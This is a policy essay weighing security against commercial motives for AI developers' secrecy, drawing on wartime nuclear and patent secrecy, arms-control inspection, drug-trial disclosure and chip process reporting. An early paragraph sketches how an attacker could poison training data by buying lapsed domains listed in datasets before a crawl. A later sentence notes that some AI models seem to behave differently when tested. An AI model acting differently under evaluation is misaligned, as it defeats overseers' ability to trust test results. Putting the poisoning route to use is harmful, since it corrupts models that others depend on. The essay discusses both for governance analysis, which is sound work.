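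People with access to a model can misuse it without knowing how its developer trained it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) cites recent work arguing that many harms stem less from openness than from availability and capability, since widely available proprietary models also enable misuse at scale. A company that sells its model to the public therefore can't prevent much misuse by hiding the size of its dataset. There are a few exceptions. If a developer filtered out papers on making viruses more dangerous, a list of those papers would help someone planning an attack. The examples used to train a model to refuse dangerous requests might also reveal which requests the developer overlooked.

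Tampering with training data depends on timing. Some public datasets list web addresses instead of storing copies of the pages. If the owner of a listed site lets the domain lapse, an attacker can buy it and plant harmful text before the next developer downloads the page. An attacker would therefore want to know which sites a developer will crawl next, when, and how heavily the model will draw on each. The sources of a finished model help an attacker only if the developer will use them again. Developers often do, which gives Google's argument some force, but attackers can already guess that Wikipedia will be one of the sources. The crawl schedule and the checks for planted text deserve more protection than the names of the sources.

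### The physicists who tried to stop publishing

Nuclear physicists faced a similar choice in 1939, just after learning that uranium atoms can split. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) used private papers and interviews to reconstruct what they did.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had feared for years that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb. In such a reaction, each splitting atom releases neutrons that split further atoms. In January 1939 Szilard asked colleagues at Columbia University to keep their work on fission secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, answered "Nuts!" By March, the Columbia physicists and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris had both found that splitting uranium does release neutrons, but whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many.

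Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay the Columbia papers. On 31 March Szilard's circle cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support.

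Joliot-Curie refused to join the pact. He believed in open science, and his group doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. If others published first, the French might lose both the credit and the funding for nuclear power research. A mistaken news release had also led them to think the main facts were already leaking in America. On 7 April they sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true value is about 2.5), and the journal printed it two weeks later. Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and the Columbia group published too.

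Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war began in September 1939, but Americans continued. In spring 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. That made it a suitable moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that the chain reaction can keep going. A senior colleague persuaded Fermi to keep the measurement secret. German scientists measured carbon's absorption themselves, wrongly concluded that it was too high, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

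A single number can therefore be a vital secret if knowing it would settle a choice that an adversary is about to make. A developer's total compute rarely does that, though a result showing that a cheap training method works might do so.

American journals began withholding papers systematically in June 1940, after two Berkeley physicists published a step towards plutonium without noticing its connection to bombs. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee released harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Californian researchers discovered plutonium that December, but the details remained unpublished until after the war, as Bernstein recounts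 in *Secrets*.

### Why every rival had to join

Voluntary secrecy failed in 1939 because a discovery becomes public as soon as one of the people who made it publishes. If each laboratory capable of a discovery has a 90% chance of staying silent, whatever the others do, the discovery stays secret 73% of the time with three laboratories, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty.

Szilard wanted the Americans to stay silent even if the French published, because the Americans would then know the French results while the French wouldn't know the American ones. Silence was a reasonable way to get ahead of the French, but it would not have kept the French figure from Germany.

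Secrecy was easier a year later because France was collapsing, British scientists were already silent, and nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor's office. Authors could also expect credit later. AI developers have no such editor because they publish on their own websites. They also work in rival countries, and some, such as the Apertus and Instella-MoE teams, release their data or data mixtures. A frontier developer's secrecy can therefore keep from a hostile state only what open developers haven't already published.

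Stopping publication can also attract attention. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the military, came across recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared, concluded that Western scientists were working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin.

The inference was correct but probably mattered less than the story suggests. Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* says Stalin may never have seen the letter. In Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says a spy's copy of a British report on whether a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941. Stalin ordered a project in September 1942 after separate intelligence about German work.

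Soviet physicists had also learned a good deal from open publications. Holloway describes how two of them used a published British paper on critical mass, the amount of material a bomb needs, to reach an estimate of 10 kilograms. In February 1941, V.A. Maslov wrote to the Soviet defence commissar to urge military use of atomic energy, citing research mostly published abroad. The Soviet Union therefore learned methods from published papers and got at most a reason to hurry from the absence of others. An AI developer that suddenly stops publishing on one technique gives rivals a similar hint. Withholding whole categories of work avoids this but also hides a lot that is harmless.

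Secrecy is hard to restore once part of a subject is public. Physics Today (2012) describes how, in late 1945, a group of young physicists at the University of Pennsylvania used an official report to work out sensitive material themselves.

### What wartime secrecy cost

Keeping technology secret can have drawbacks even when the danger is real. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the US Patent Office's secrecy orders during the Second World War. From July 1940 the office could suspend a patent application and forbid the applicant to disclose the invention. It issued about 11,200 of these orders, covering roughly one application in 25 and inventions ranging from radar to synthetic rubber. Nearly all of those still in force ended on 30 November 1945.

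The office had picked the more important inventions to keep secret, so Gross couldn't just compare them with others. Instead, he used the fact that secrecy ended on a common date, which meant an application from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years but one from 1945 for only a few months. He compared the secret patents from each year with other patents from the same year and field, and looked at how the gap changed as secrecy became shorter. He measured later invention by whether subsequent patents cited the earlier ones.

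Among applicants without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The difference came mainly from citations in patents filed three to four years after the original, and then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on work but did not suppress the ideas permanently. Gross found no detectable effect for government contractors, who could ask permission to share their inventions with military suppliers.

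Companies with a higher share of secret patent applications in a field were also more likely to stop patenting there, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without government contracts. Gross also searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in patent titles during the war. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none from secret patents did until after the 1946 edition.

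There is good evidence that the orders kept technology out of public view. New terms from the titles of secret patents became more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when the orders ended. This doesn't show whether the orders also kept the technology from spies. The citation data are also incomplete, because the Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947.

Gross notes that established companies may benefit from secrecy if it holds back competing inventions. An AI developer that is already ahead could gain from a security rule that applies to everyone, so its support for such a rule is weak evidence that the danger is real.

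### When inspection creates its own danger

Countries or companies that agree to limit AI development will need a way to check on one another. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but that what they see may help their own side attack the country that admitted them. If no level of inspection is both informative enough and safe enough, the two sides keep arming, even though both would save money by stopping.

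A simplified version of their model shows how the two requirements conflict. Suppose that a country would gain 100 by secretly building a weapon, that each attempt costs 1, and that keeping the agreement is worth 20. The country loses the 20 if inspectors catch it, and also if it succeeds, because the new weapon ends the agreement. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p* and inspectors detect a failed one with probability *d*, the country complies when

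20 × [*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] ≥ 100*p* − 1.

Suppose also that inspections good enough to catch more than 60% of cheating would expose the country's defences.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Detection needed | Is an agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | Yes |
| 10% | 39% | Yes |
| 15% | 65% | No |
| 20% | 94% | No |

Arms agreements need more intrusive inspections when it is easier to cheat quickly. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without any inspections, because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. They failed to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how far its military stocks had run down.

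Iraq in the 1990s shows that secrecy is not always a sign of guilt. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and security service because he feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of banned weapons, but Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The sceptical buyer in Milgrom's disclosure model would have made the same mistake, because the model assumes that revealing good news does the seller no harm.

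Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept them at its own sites. The final arrangement included a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

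The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses a similar approach called managed access. A country facing a challenge inspection can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit chemical analysis to checking for banned or controlled substances, and have inspectors choose rooms at random instead of entering all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has hidden doesn't break the treaty. Managed access works best when inspectors are looking for something specific, such as a listed chemical.

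Some questions about AI training are specific enough for managed access. An inspector might confirm that a run stayed below an agreed number of operations without seeing the model's design, perhaps using technical checks on the chips. Confirming that a dataset contains no pirated books is harder, because the inspector may have to search all of it and could learn the developer's data mixture by doing so.

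Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect everything and report only whether each side had complied. Both sides would have to trust the third party, however, and the CIA reportedly infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq. Better inspections also can't produce an agreement on their own, because, as Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues, the two sides must be open to a deal before they can consider how to enforce it.

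### Would openness tighten the race?

Openness might also be dangerous even if it doesn't help an enemy. Bostrom (2017) argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness could make the race to build very advanced AI more closely contested. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them will be near the front.

If the leading developer is nine months ahead and needs six months to make its system controllable, it can pause and still be first. If openness has reduced its lead to three months, a pause may let a less careful developer overtake it. The same problem arises if a safe system is slower or less capable than an unsafe one, because only a developer that is well ahead can use the safe system and keep its lead.

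Bostrom also gave several arguments for openness. Outsiders can correct a developer's wishful thinking about safety, which is harder to judge than capability because there is less objective feedback. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the technology. In *Clopen AI*, a response to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper, Krakovna (2016) agreed that many people justifiably fear such a concentration of power. Developers that expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race also have less reason to cut corners. Bostrom's last argument, which was stronger in 2017 than it is now, was that publishing may do little to tighten a race whose decisive stage is still far off, since the information would have spread by then anyway.

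Secrecy can make a race worse too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models competition between states to build superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which they prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to. A state that can't see its rival holding back may wrongly assume the rival is racing. The loss curves published in late 2026 could help prevent this mistake, although Bostrom thought openness about capabilities might also intensify a race. He clearly favoured openness about safety techniques, goals and governance.

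Bostrom's argument therefore supports secrecy about training methods and perhaps data mixtures, but not about the names of common web sources or the total compute used to train a model, since disclosing these would hardly help a competitor catch up. The argument also depends on the leader using its lead for safety. A developer that uses the extra months to release products sooner benefits commercially from secrecy without providing the safety benefit meant to justify it.

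### Telling a security reason from a commercial one

A developer can have both commercial and security reasons for secrecy, so showing that it profits from secrecy doesn't prove that its security reason is false. But it should be able to describe the attack that disclosure would enable. "Bad actors could use this" is too vague. If the developer says that an attacker could buy lapsed domains from a list of training sources before the next crawl, an outside expert could assess that claim and tell which part of the list to withhold.

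Security justifies secrecy only if the information is also still secret. If another developer has published an equivalent method, or a hostile state can download the same dataset, withholding it mostly inconveniences the public. Szilard's plan ran into this problem when the French published.

The most revealing test of a security claim is probably who else gets the information. Breit's committee shared sensitive papers with researchers who needed them, including people at competing laboratories. A company worried about hostile states should likewise be willing to inform a government or a vetted auditor that can protect the information. It might reasonably fear a leak, but then it should ask for better protection rather than refuse. A company that withholds an operation count from everyone, including a regulator bound to confidentiality, is probably not protecting it from foreign spies.

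Where possible, someone without a commercial stake should decide whether security justifies secrecy. Reviewers from government agencies, rather than patent applicants, decided whether inventions were too dangerous to publish. In the records that Gross found, they turned down secrecy for about 19,000 applications and imposed it on 8,475. But government reviewers have their own bias towards secrecy. One agency could impose a secrecy order, but all four had to agree to lift it, and a contemporary official observed a natural tendency to "play it safe".

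A security restriction should also end when the danger does. The crawl schedule for a model that finished training two years ago is of little use to an attacker unless the developer will reuse it. Commercial secrets also lose value over time, so an expiry date is weak evidence that the motive is security, but a developer that cites security is harder to believe if it won't set any date for review.

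A real security rule sometimes works against the company's interests. Anderson held back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof, and Fermi gave up credit for an important measurement. A developer that cites security is more believable if it withholds impressive results as well as embarrassing ones than if it withholds its compute figures only when they are unflattering.

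## What happened when drug companies had to reveal their trials?

Drug companies used to withhold disappointing results far more often than impressive ones. Researchers measured the difference by comparing what doctors could read with the complete results that companies had to give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Nobody holds such a complete record for AI.

### What a company gains by hiding a failure

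A clinical trial tests a drug on people, often against a placebo (a dummy treatment). Phase 1 trials check safety, phase 2 trials look for signs in a few hundred patients that the drug works, and phase 3 trials test it in thousands. A company that publishes a failed trial will probably sell less of the drug. If it hides the failure, a doctor who reads its two favourable trials can't tell whether it ran two or seven. In Grossman's argument, hiding the failure shouldn't help because buyers assume the worst about anything a seller withholds, but they can only do so if they know something was withheld.

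*Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (Kao, 2022) gives the example of Vioxx, a painkiller that 80 million patients were using when Merck withdrew it. Merck had found years earlier that the drug increased the risk of heart attacks, but withheld the findings because it feared an unfavourable comparison with Celebrex, Pfizer's competing drug.

Failures are also useful to rivals. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) used data on drug projects from 1997 to 2014 to see what companies did with their own phase 2 projects after a competitor abandoned one.

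| Competitor's abandoned project | Change in the rate at which companies dropped their own |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same technology | More than doubled |
| Different disease, same technology | Up 18% |
| Same disease, different technology | None on average |

Losing a competitor should encourage a company to continue, but the technical warning from the competitor's failure mattered more. Krieger estimates that without such warnings, companies would have spent over $2 billion more on phase 2 trials. A company that hides a failure therefore leaves its rivals to spend money on an approach that has already failed. Similar projects might fail at the same time for the same reason, but Krieger's checks suggest this doesn't explain the result.

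Kao tested whether competition makes companies hide results. When the FDA approves an important new drug, the market for treating that disease becomes more competitive, and nobody can predict the exact date of approval. After such approvals, other companies' trials for the same disease were 13% less likely to have reported results. The decline affected strong projects as well as weak ones, so companies weren't only hiding bad news. Some companies also seem to have delayed reporting so that rivals couldn't use the results to invalidate future patents.

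This is better evidence that competition causes secrecy than the earlier comparisons of concentrated industries, because Kao could observe a change in competition. But the effect is small. Kao roughly calculates that without it, 1,374 more trials would have reported results. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the sample included more than 147,000 trials, and only 30% reported results within two years, so most of the missing results must have other causes.

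### What the regulator knew about antidepressants

Before a company runs a trial to support an application to sell a drug, it sends the FDA a protocol that names the main measure of success, called the primary endpoint, and the method of analysis. It later submits the results of that analysis along with the raw data, which FDA statisticians check. The company can't hide a bad trial from the FDA or choose a more flattering endpoint after seeing the results. For a long time, though, little prevented companies from leaving bad trials out of medical journals or changing the endpoints in the trials they published.

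Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared FDA reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004 with the journal articles on the same trials. Their colleagues had obtained some of the reviews through freedom-of-information requests. They looked for an article on each of the 74 trials and wrote to the manufacturer when they couldn't find one.

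| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgment | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of those 51 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 (51%) positive.

The eleven articles that conflicted with the FDA's judgment presented some other favourable result as if it were the main one, and nine of them omitted the disappointing primary result. This is misleading even if every number is correct. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one measure, and researchers record ten unrelated measures. The chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the researchers choose one measure in advance, the chance of a false success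 stays at 5%.

Turner and colleagues also calculated how much better patients did on the drugs than on placebo, dividing the difference between the two groups by the spread among patients. On this standard measure, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. On a depression scale with a spread of 8 points, the average benefit would appear to be 3.3 points instead of 2.5. For individual drugs, the journals exaggerated the effect by 11% to 69%. They misled doctors about the size of the benefit, but each drug still beat placebo when the researchers pooled its trials.

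The study can't show whether negative trials went unpublished because companies didn't submit them or because journals rejected them. It also covers only one class of drug, and it counts a trial as unpublished if its results appeared only in an article that combined several trials.

The FDA had nearly everything it needed to decide which drugs to approve, but doctors choosing between those drugs had an incomplete and flattering record. Confidential disclosure to a regulator helps the regulator make decisions, but may not help anyone else make theirs. Some of what the FDA knew was public, but doctors had to know that its reviews existed and read them drug by drug. Kao notes that the agency releases summaries of trial findings only for drugs it approves. It more recently began publishing the letters in which it declines to approve drugs, but appeared to have paused this by November 2026, according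 to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

### Did publication improve?

A follow-up by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had published all 15 positive trials as positive. Of the 15 others, seven (47%) had been openly reported as unsuccessful, compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The 2022 paper counts 4 of 37 for the older group, slightly different from the 3 of 36 in the original.)

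The exaggeration of benefit fell from 0.10 to 0.05. The newer drugs also had smaller effects, so the exaggeration was still about a fifth of their true benefit, down from a third. The sample is small, and five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone. The researchers found no selective publication for the two drugs approved in 2013.

Turner and colleagues think new disclosure rules probably contributed greatly to the improvement, but they acknowledge that lawsuits and publicity about antidepressants might have produced much of it without them.

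### A lawsuit, a journal rule and a law

In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline for fraud, accusing it of concealing trials in children and teenagers that cast doubt on the safety and effectiveness of paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil. GlaxoSmithKline settled that August for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trials online. Spitzer could bring the case without relying on a general duty to publish because the company had promoted favourable information while hiding the rest.

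The same year, an international group of medical editors announced that their journals would publish a trial only if its sponsor had publicly registered it before it began. The rule took effect in 2005, and registrations rose 73% in five months that year. Companies complied without legislation because they wanted to persuade doctors with articles in those journals. The editor of the *Physical Review* had similar power over physicists in 1940, but he used it to keep research secret.

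Registration lets doctors see when trials go unpublished. If a company registers seven trials and publishes two, anyone can tell that five are missing. The register also lists each trial's planned endpoint, so readers can check whether the authors switched to another. The disadvantage for companies is that rivals learn early which drugs they are testing. Enforcement is also imperfect. Turner and colleagues report that many journals supporting the registration rule still publish trials that sponsors registered late or not at all.

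A 2007 US law added a requirement that drug companies post trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a government website, within a year of collecting the final data on the primary endpoint. A rule that took effect in 2017 clarified and broadened this requirement. According to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), the requirement applies to good and bad results, whether or not the drug is approved. A company seeking approval for a new use can sometimes delay posting for up to two more years, which protects some of the commercial value of its results.

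### Who obeyed

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre) checked 4,209 trials with results due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 40.9% of the trials and on time or late for 63.8%, leaving 1,523 unreported.

Universities and government agencies were less likely than companies to report results on time, even though they have less to fear from competitors. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and similar sponsors. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate, 31.4%. Organisations that ran many trials did much better than those that ran few. Much of the information is therefore probably missing because sponsors lacked staff or experience, not because they wanted to hide it. But overdue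 company trials were more likely than overdue non-commercial ones to stay unreported, as one would expect if companies were deliberately withholding a smaller number of results.

The European Commission also requires sponsors to report trial results within 12 months. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) audited compliance with this rule and found that companies were again more likely to report than other sponsors.

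The FDA can impose fines of more than $10,000 a day for each late trial. For the 1,523 missing trials, that would have been over $15 million a day. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2022 that more than $5 billion in possible fines had gone uncollected. RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* says the agency's website shows no fines for reporting violations in the past five years.

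Reporting has improved slightly. The FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of trials that the law very probably covers, compared with 36% in DeVito and colleagues' audit, although the two counts use different methods. On 30 March, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. If reminders fail, it can issue a formal notice of noncompliance and then a fine. It sent these notices to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

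Competition may affect the quality of compliance as well as the amount. Informa Connect's *Competition shapes how sponsors comply with trial disclosure rules* (2025) describes research in which competition led companies to report sooner but also to make more changes to their trials' stated objectives. The earlier reporting conflicts with Kao's finding. Changing the objectives can make a trial's results harder to judge even when the company meets its reporting deadline.

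### When rivals wait for each other's results

The 2017 rule seems to have increased disclosure even without fines. In *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues found that the share of phase 2 trials with reported results rose from 60% to 75% for unsuccessful trials and from 85% to 92% for successful ones. The increase was larger for unsuccessful trials, whose results companies had been more inclined to hide.

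The disclosure rule may also have slowed research. After the rule, the median length of a phase 2 trial rose from 700 days to about 900, and the share of phase 1 trials followed by another trial within a year fell from nearly 70% to below 50%. Cunningham and colleagues think companies were waiting to learn from each other.

A simplified version of their model shows why a company can gain by waiting. Suppose a trial costs 30 and has a 40% chance of earning 100, so running it now yields an average profit of 10. A rival is already testing a drug so similar that either both will work or neither will, and the market has room for both.

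- If the rival must publish, the company can wait and spend 30 only if the drug works. That is worth 0.4 × (100 − 30) = 28, or about 25 if delay costs a tenth of the value.
- If the rival will publish nothing, waiting is worth only 9, so the company should start now.

When neither company has started, each would prefer the other to go first. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because much of it compares trials before and after the rule, and costs or technology may also have changed. But companies were less likely to start a phase 2 trial when many related trials had finished without yet reporting results, and this pattern appeared only from 2017. Mandatory disclosure can therefore keep companies from repeating failures but also delay a successful drug.

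### Europe opens the files

The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the European Union, started releasing trial reports on request in 2010. Under a policy adopted in 2014, it also publishes these reports, which can run to thousands of pages, without a request after it decides on an application, even if it refuses approval. Companies may ask to black out commercially confidential passages, but the agency makes the decision. It suspended most of this publication in 2018 while moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and began to resume it in 2023.

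Companies challenged the release of their reports in court. In 2013 AbbVie and InterMune won temporary orders that stopped the agency from releasing theirs. PTC Therapeutics later argued that its entire report should be presumed confidential, because a competitor could use it as a guide to winning approval. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in January 2020. A company has to identify the sensitive passages and explain how releasing them would harm it, and a merely hypothetical risk isn't enough. Under the same standard, an AI developer could probably defend withholding its filtering code, but would find it harder to defend withholding the name of a public dataset.

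### Sharing a secret with someone who needs it

The drug industry also has ways to let outsiders use secret information without publishing it. A company that makes pills may buy the active ingredient from a supplier that doesn't want to reveal its manufacturing process. The supplier can send the details to the FDA in a drug master file:

1. The supplier files the process with the FDA and gives its customer a letter authorising the agency to consult the file.
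2. The customer includes the letter in its own application to sell the pills.
3. FDA reviewers read the file as part of that application. If they find a problem, they send the details to the supplier and tell the customer only that the file has deficiencies.

The customer never learns the supplier's process, but can't sell the pills until the FDA is satisfied. A company that supplies training data to AI developers could use a similar arrangement, if a regulator had a reason to read the file. Nobody outside the agency can check its judgment, though, which is the same weakness the antidepressant study exposed.

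Controlled access lets independent researchers do some of that checking. The YODA Project at Yale University decides who may use trial data from Johnson & Johnson and other companies. Vivli, a non-profit, runs a similar platform for data from many companies and universities. Researchers submit a question and an analysis plan, and sign an agreement that protects patients' privacy. They typically analyse individual patients' records in a secure online workspace and take away only their results.

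This kind of access can overturn a published conclusion. In 2015 Le Noury and colleagues published a reanalysis in the *BMJ* of one of the paroxetine trials in teenagers, using patient data that GlaxoSmithKline let them examine through its remote system. The original article had described the drug as effective and generally well tolerated. Le Noury's team found it no better than placebo and more harmful than the article had suggested. But companies join these schemes voluntarily, and researchers can't request data from a trial they don't know exists, so controlled access works best alongside a public register.

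### Where AI differs from drugs

Outsiders can catch a drug company hiding a failed trial because the company wrote down beforehand what it would measure and what would count as success. AI developers don't have to do this before a training run, and they can choose which benchmarks to publish after seeing the scores. A safety test is closer to a clinical trial, since a developer could register beforehand which model it will test, how, and what result would count as a failure. Without such a register, nobody could check whether a developer had obeyed a rule to publish every result.

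The FDA gets complete data because companies can't sell a new drug without its approval. Almost a third of results are missing where the only threat is a fine that nobody collects. AI developers can generally release a model without a licence, so a regulator that asks for their data has much less leverage.

Drug companies can also publish trial results without losing their legal protection against copies. Patents stop rivals from copying the drug, and for some years after approval, data exclusivity stops them from relying on the original company's trial data to get a copy approved. In the United States, data exclusivity lasts five years for a drug with a new active ingredient. AI developers can patent some methods, but a data mixture usually has only trade-secret protection, which ends once the mixture is published. Disclosure therefore often has a higher commercial cost for AI developers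 than for drug companies.

Drug law requires companies to report how well a drug worked in trials, but lets them keep much of the manufacturing process confidential. The closest equivalent for AI would be to publish all safety test results, including the bad ones, and show the data mixture only to a regulator. This division suits drugs because a pill works the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. Some AI models seem to recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently, so their test results are less reliable and outsiders have more reason to ask how developers trained them.

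## Why do chipmakers reveal some facts and hide others?

Any rival can buy a chip and measure it, so chipmakers can hide less of their work than drug companies or AI developers can. They still choose what to publish about a new process, the set of steps and dimensions they use to make one generation of chips. They usually announce new processes at the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), an engineering conference held each December. Their papers have traditionally included pitches (the distances between repeated features such as transistors or wires) and electrical results in ordinary units.

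Chipmakers seldom explain why they publish, but several groups can use the information. A company that designs phone chips has to choose a manufacturer before a new process is in production, so it wants to know how fast, dense and reliable the chips will be. Engineers looking for jobs can see who does the most advanced work. A chipmaker can probably impress both groups with results alone, but suppliers of machines and materials need to know what dimensions their products must handle, and those dimensions would also interest a rival.

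### What TSMC left out

In December 2019 Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, presented a paper on its 5-nanometre process. The analyst Scotten Jones complained on SemiWiki, a chip-industry website, that the paper gave no pitches (the spacing between repeated features on a chip) and that most of its graphs lacked real units. Two years earlier, Intel and GlobalFoundries had given both for comparable processes. The compute scale in OpenAI's GPT-4 report also lacked real units.

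TSMC published the results a customer would want. It reported 1.84 times the logic density of its previous process, and either 15% more speed or 30% less power. It also gave the size of its memory cell, 0.021 square micrometres. When Jones asked which of the two types of transistor used a new high-speed material, the presenter said only one did but wouldn't say which.

Session chairs at the conference told Jones that they had rejected another leading company's paper that year for lack of data, and had debated whether to admit TSMC's. Conference organisers have less power over TSMC than medical editors had over drug companies, because a paper like TSMC's attracts attendees.

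Jones estimated some of the missing dimensions. Designers build logic from small blocks called standard cells. A cell's height is the wire pitch times the number of tracks, and its width depends on the gate pitch, the distance between neighbouring transistors' gates.

- Jones had heard that the wire pitch would fall from 40 to 28 nanometres. If the number of tracks stayed at six, that alone would make the cells 40 ÷ 28 = 1.43 times as dense.
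- Reducing the gate pitch from 54 to 50 nanometres would add a factor of 1.08.
- Placing neighbouring cells closer together would add about 1.18.

The product is 1.82, close to TSMC's 1.84. But the calculation began with industry gossip, so a well-connected competitor could have done it more easily than an ordinary reader.

TSMC has not become steadily more secretive since then. *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, by James, reports that TSMC disclosed the memory cell size and metal pitch of the 3-nanometre processes it presented at the 2022 conference. The disclosure included the unflattering fact that memory cells in one version were no smaller than those in the 5-nanometre process.

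TSMC's 2-nanometre paper, from December 2024, gave neither pitches nor a memory cell size. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, called it a marketing paper. An early version included a chart of power efficiency. Jones measured the chart and found that it implied a 55% improvement over the previous process, although TSMC had announced 30%. TSMC left the chart out of the final version, and Jones didn't know why. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep-dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node* (2024) was more positive about the paper, but the main figures it reported were also relative to TSMC's previous process. Those figures would help a customer decide whether to upgrade, but wouldn't help an engineer compare TSMC's transistors with Intel's.

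### A name that used to be a measurement

TSMC continued to publish one number in nanometres, the name of the process. These names once described real dimensions. The journalist Samuel Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense* that engineers used to track two, the length of a transistor's gate and half the pitch of the metal wires. For a long time the two were nearly equal, so either could serve as the name. Each generation shrank both by about 30%, which roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

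In the mid-1990s chipmakers began to shrink gates faster than wires. Later they improved transistors in ways that didn't require a shorter gate, such as straining the silicon or building the transistor around a vertical fin, but they kept using smaller numbers in the names of new manufacturing processes.

| Process name | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| 130 nm | Gates 70 nm long |
| 22 nm (Intel, 2011) | Gates 26 nm long, half-pitch 40 nm, fins 8 nm wide |
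| 5 nm (industry roadmap, 2020) | Gate pitch 48 nm, metal pitch 36 nm |

The same name can also describe quite different products. Jones reported that TSMC's and Samsung's 7-nanometre processes were similarly dense, but that TSMC then increased density by a factor of 1.84 and Samsung by only 1.33. TSMC's "5 nanometre" chips would therefore fit about 38% more transistors into the same area than Samsung's. Intel's "10 nanometre" process was comparable to its competitors' "7 nanometre" processes.

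Similarly, an AI developer could keep accurately reporting the number of operations in its final training runs even if those runs made up less and less of the work behind its models.

Engineers have proposed several replacements for process names. Paolo Gargini, who led the industry's roadmap, suggested listing the gate pitch, the metal pitch and the number of layers of transistors. The roadmap's version of "5 nanometre" would then become G48M36T1. Multiplying the two pitches gives a good estimate of the smallest possible area for a transistor, which in this case is 48 × 36 = 1,728 square nanometres. Jones's estimates for TSMC's process give 50 × 28 = 1,400. But outsiders can't use this measure without the two pitches, which TSMC left out of its 2019 and 2024 papers.

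In 2017, Mark Bohr of Intel advocated a measure of transistor density. It combines the number of transistors per square millimetre in two common circuits, one simple and one complex, weighted by how often each circuit occurs in a typical design.

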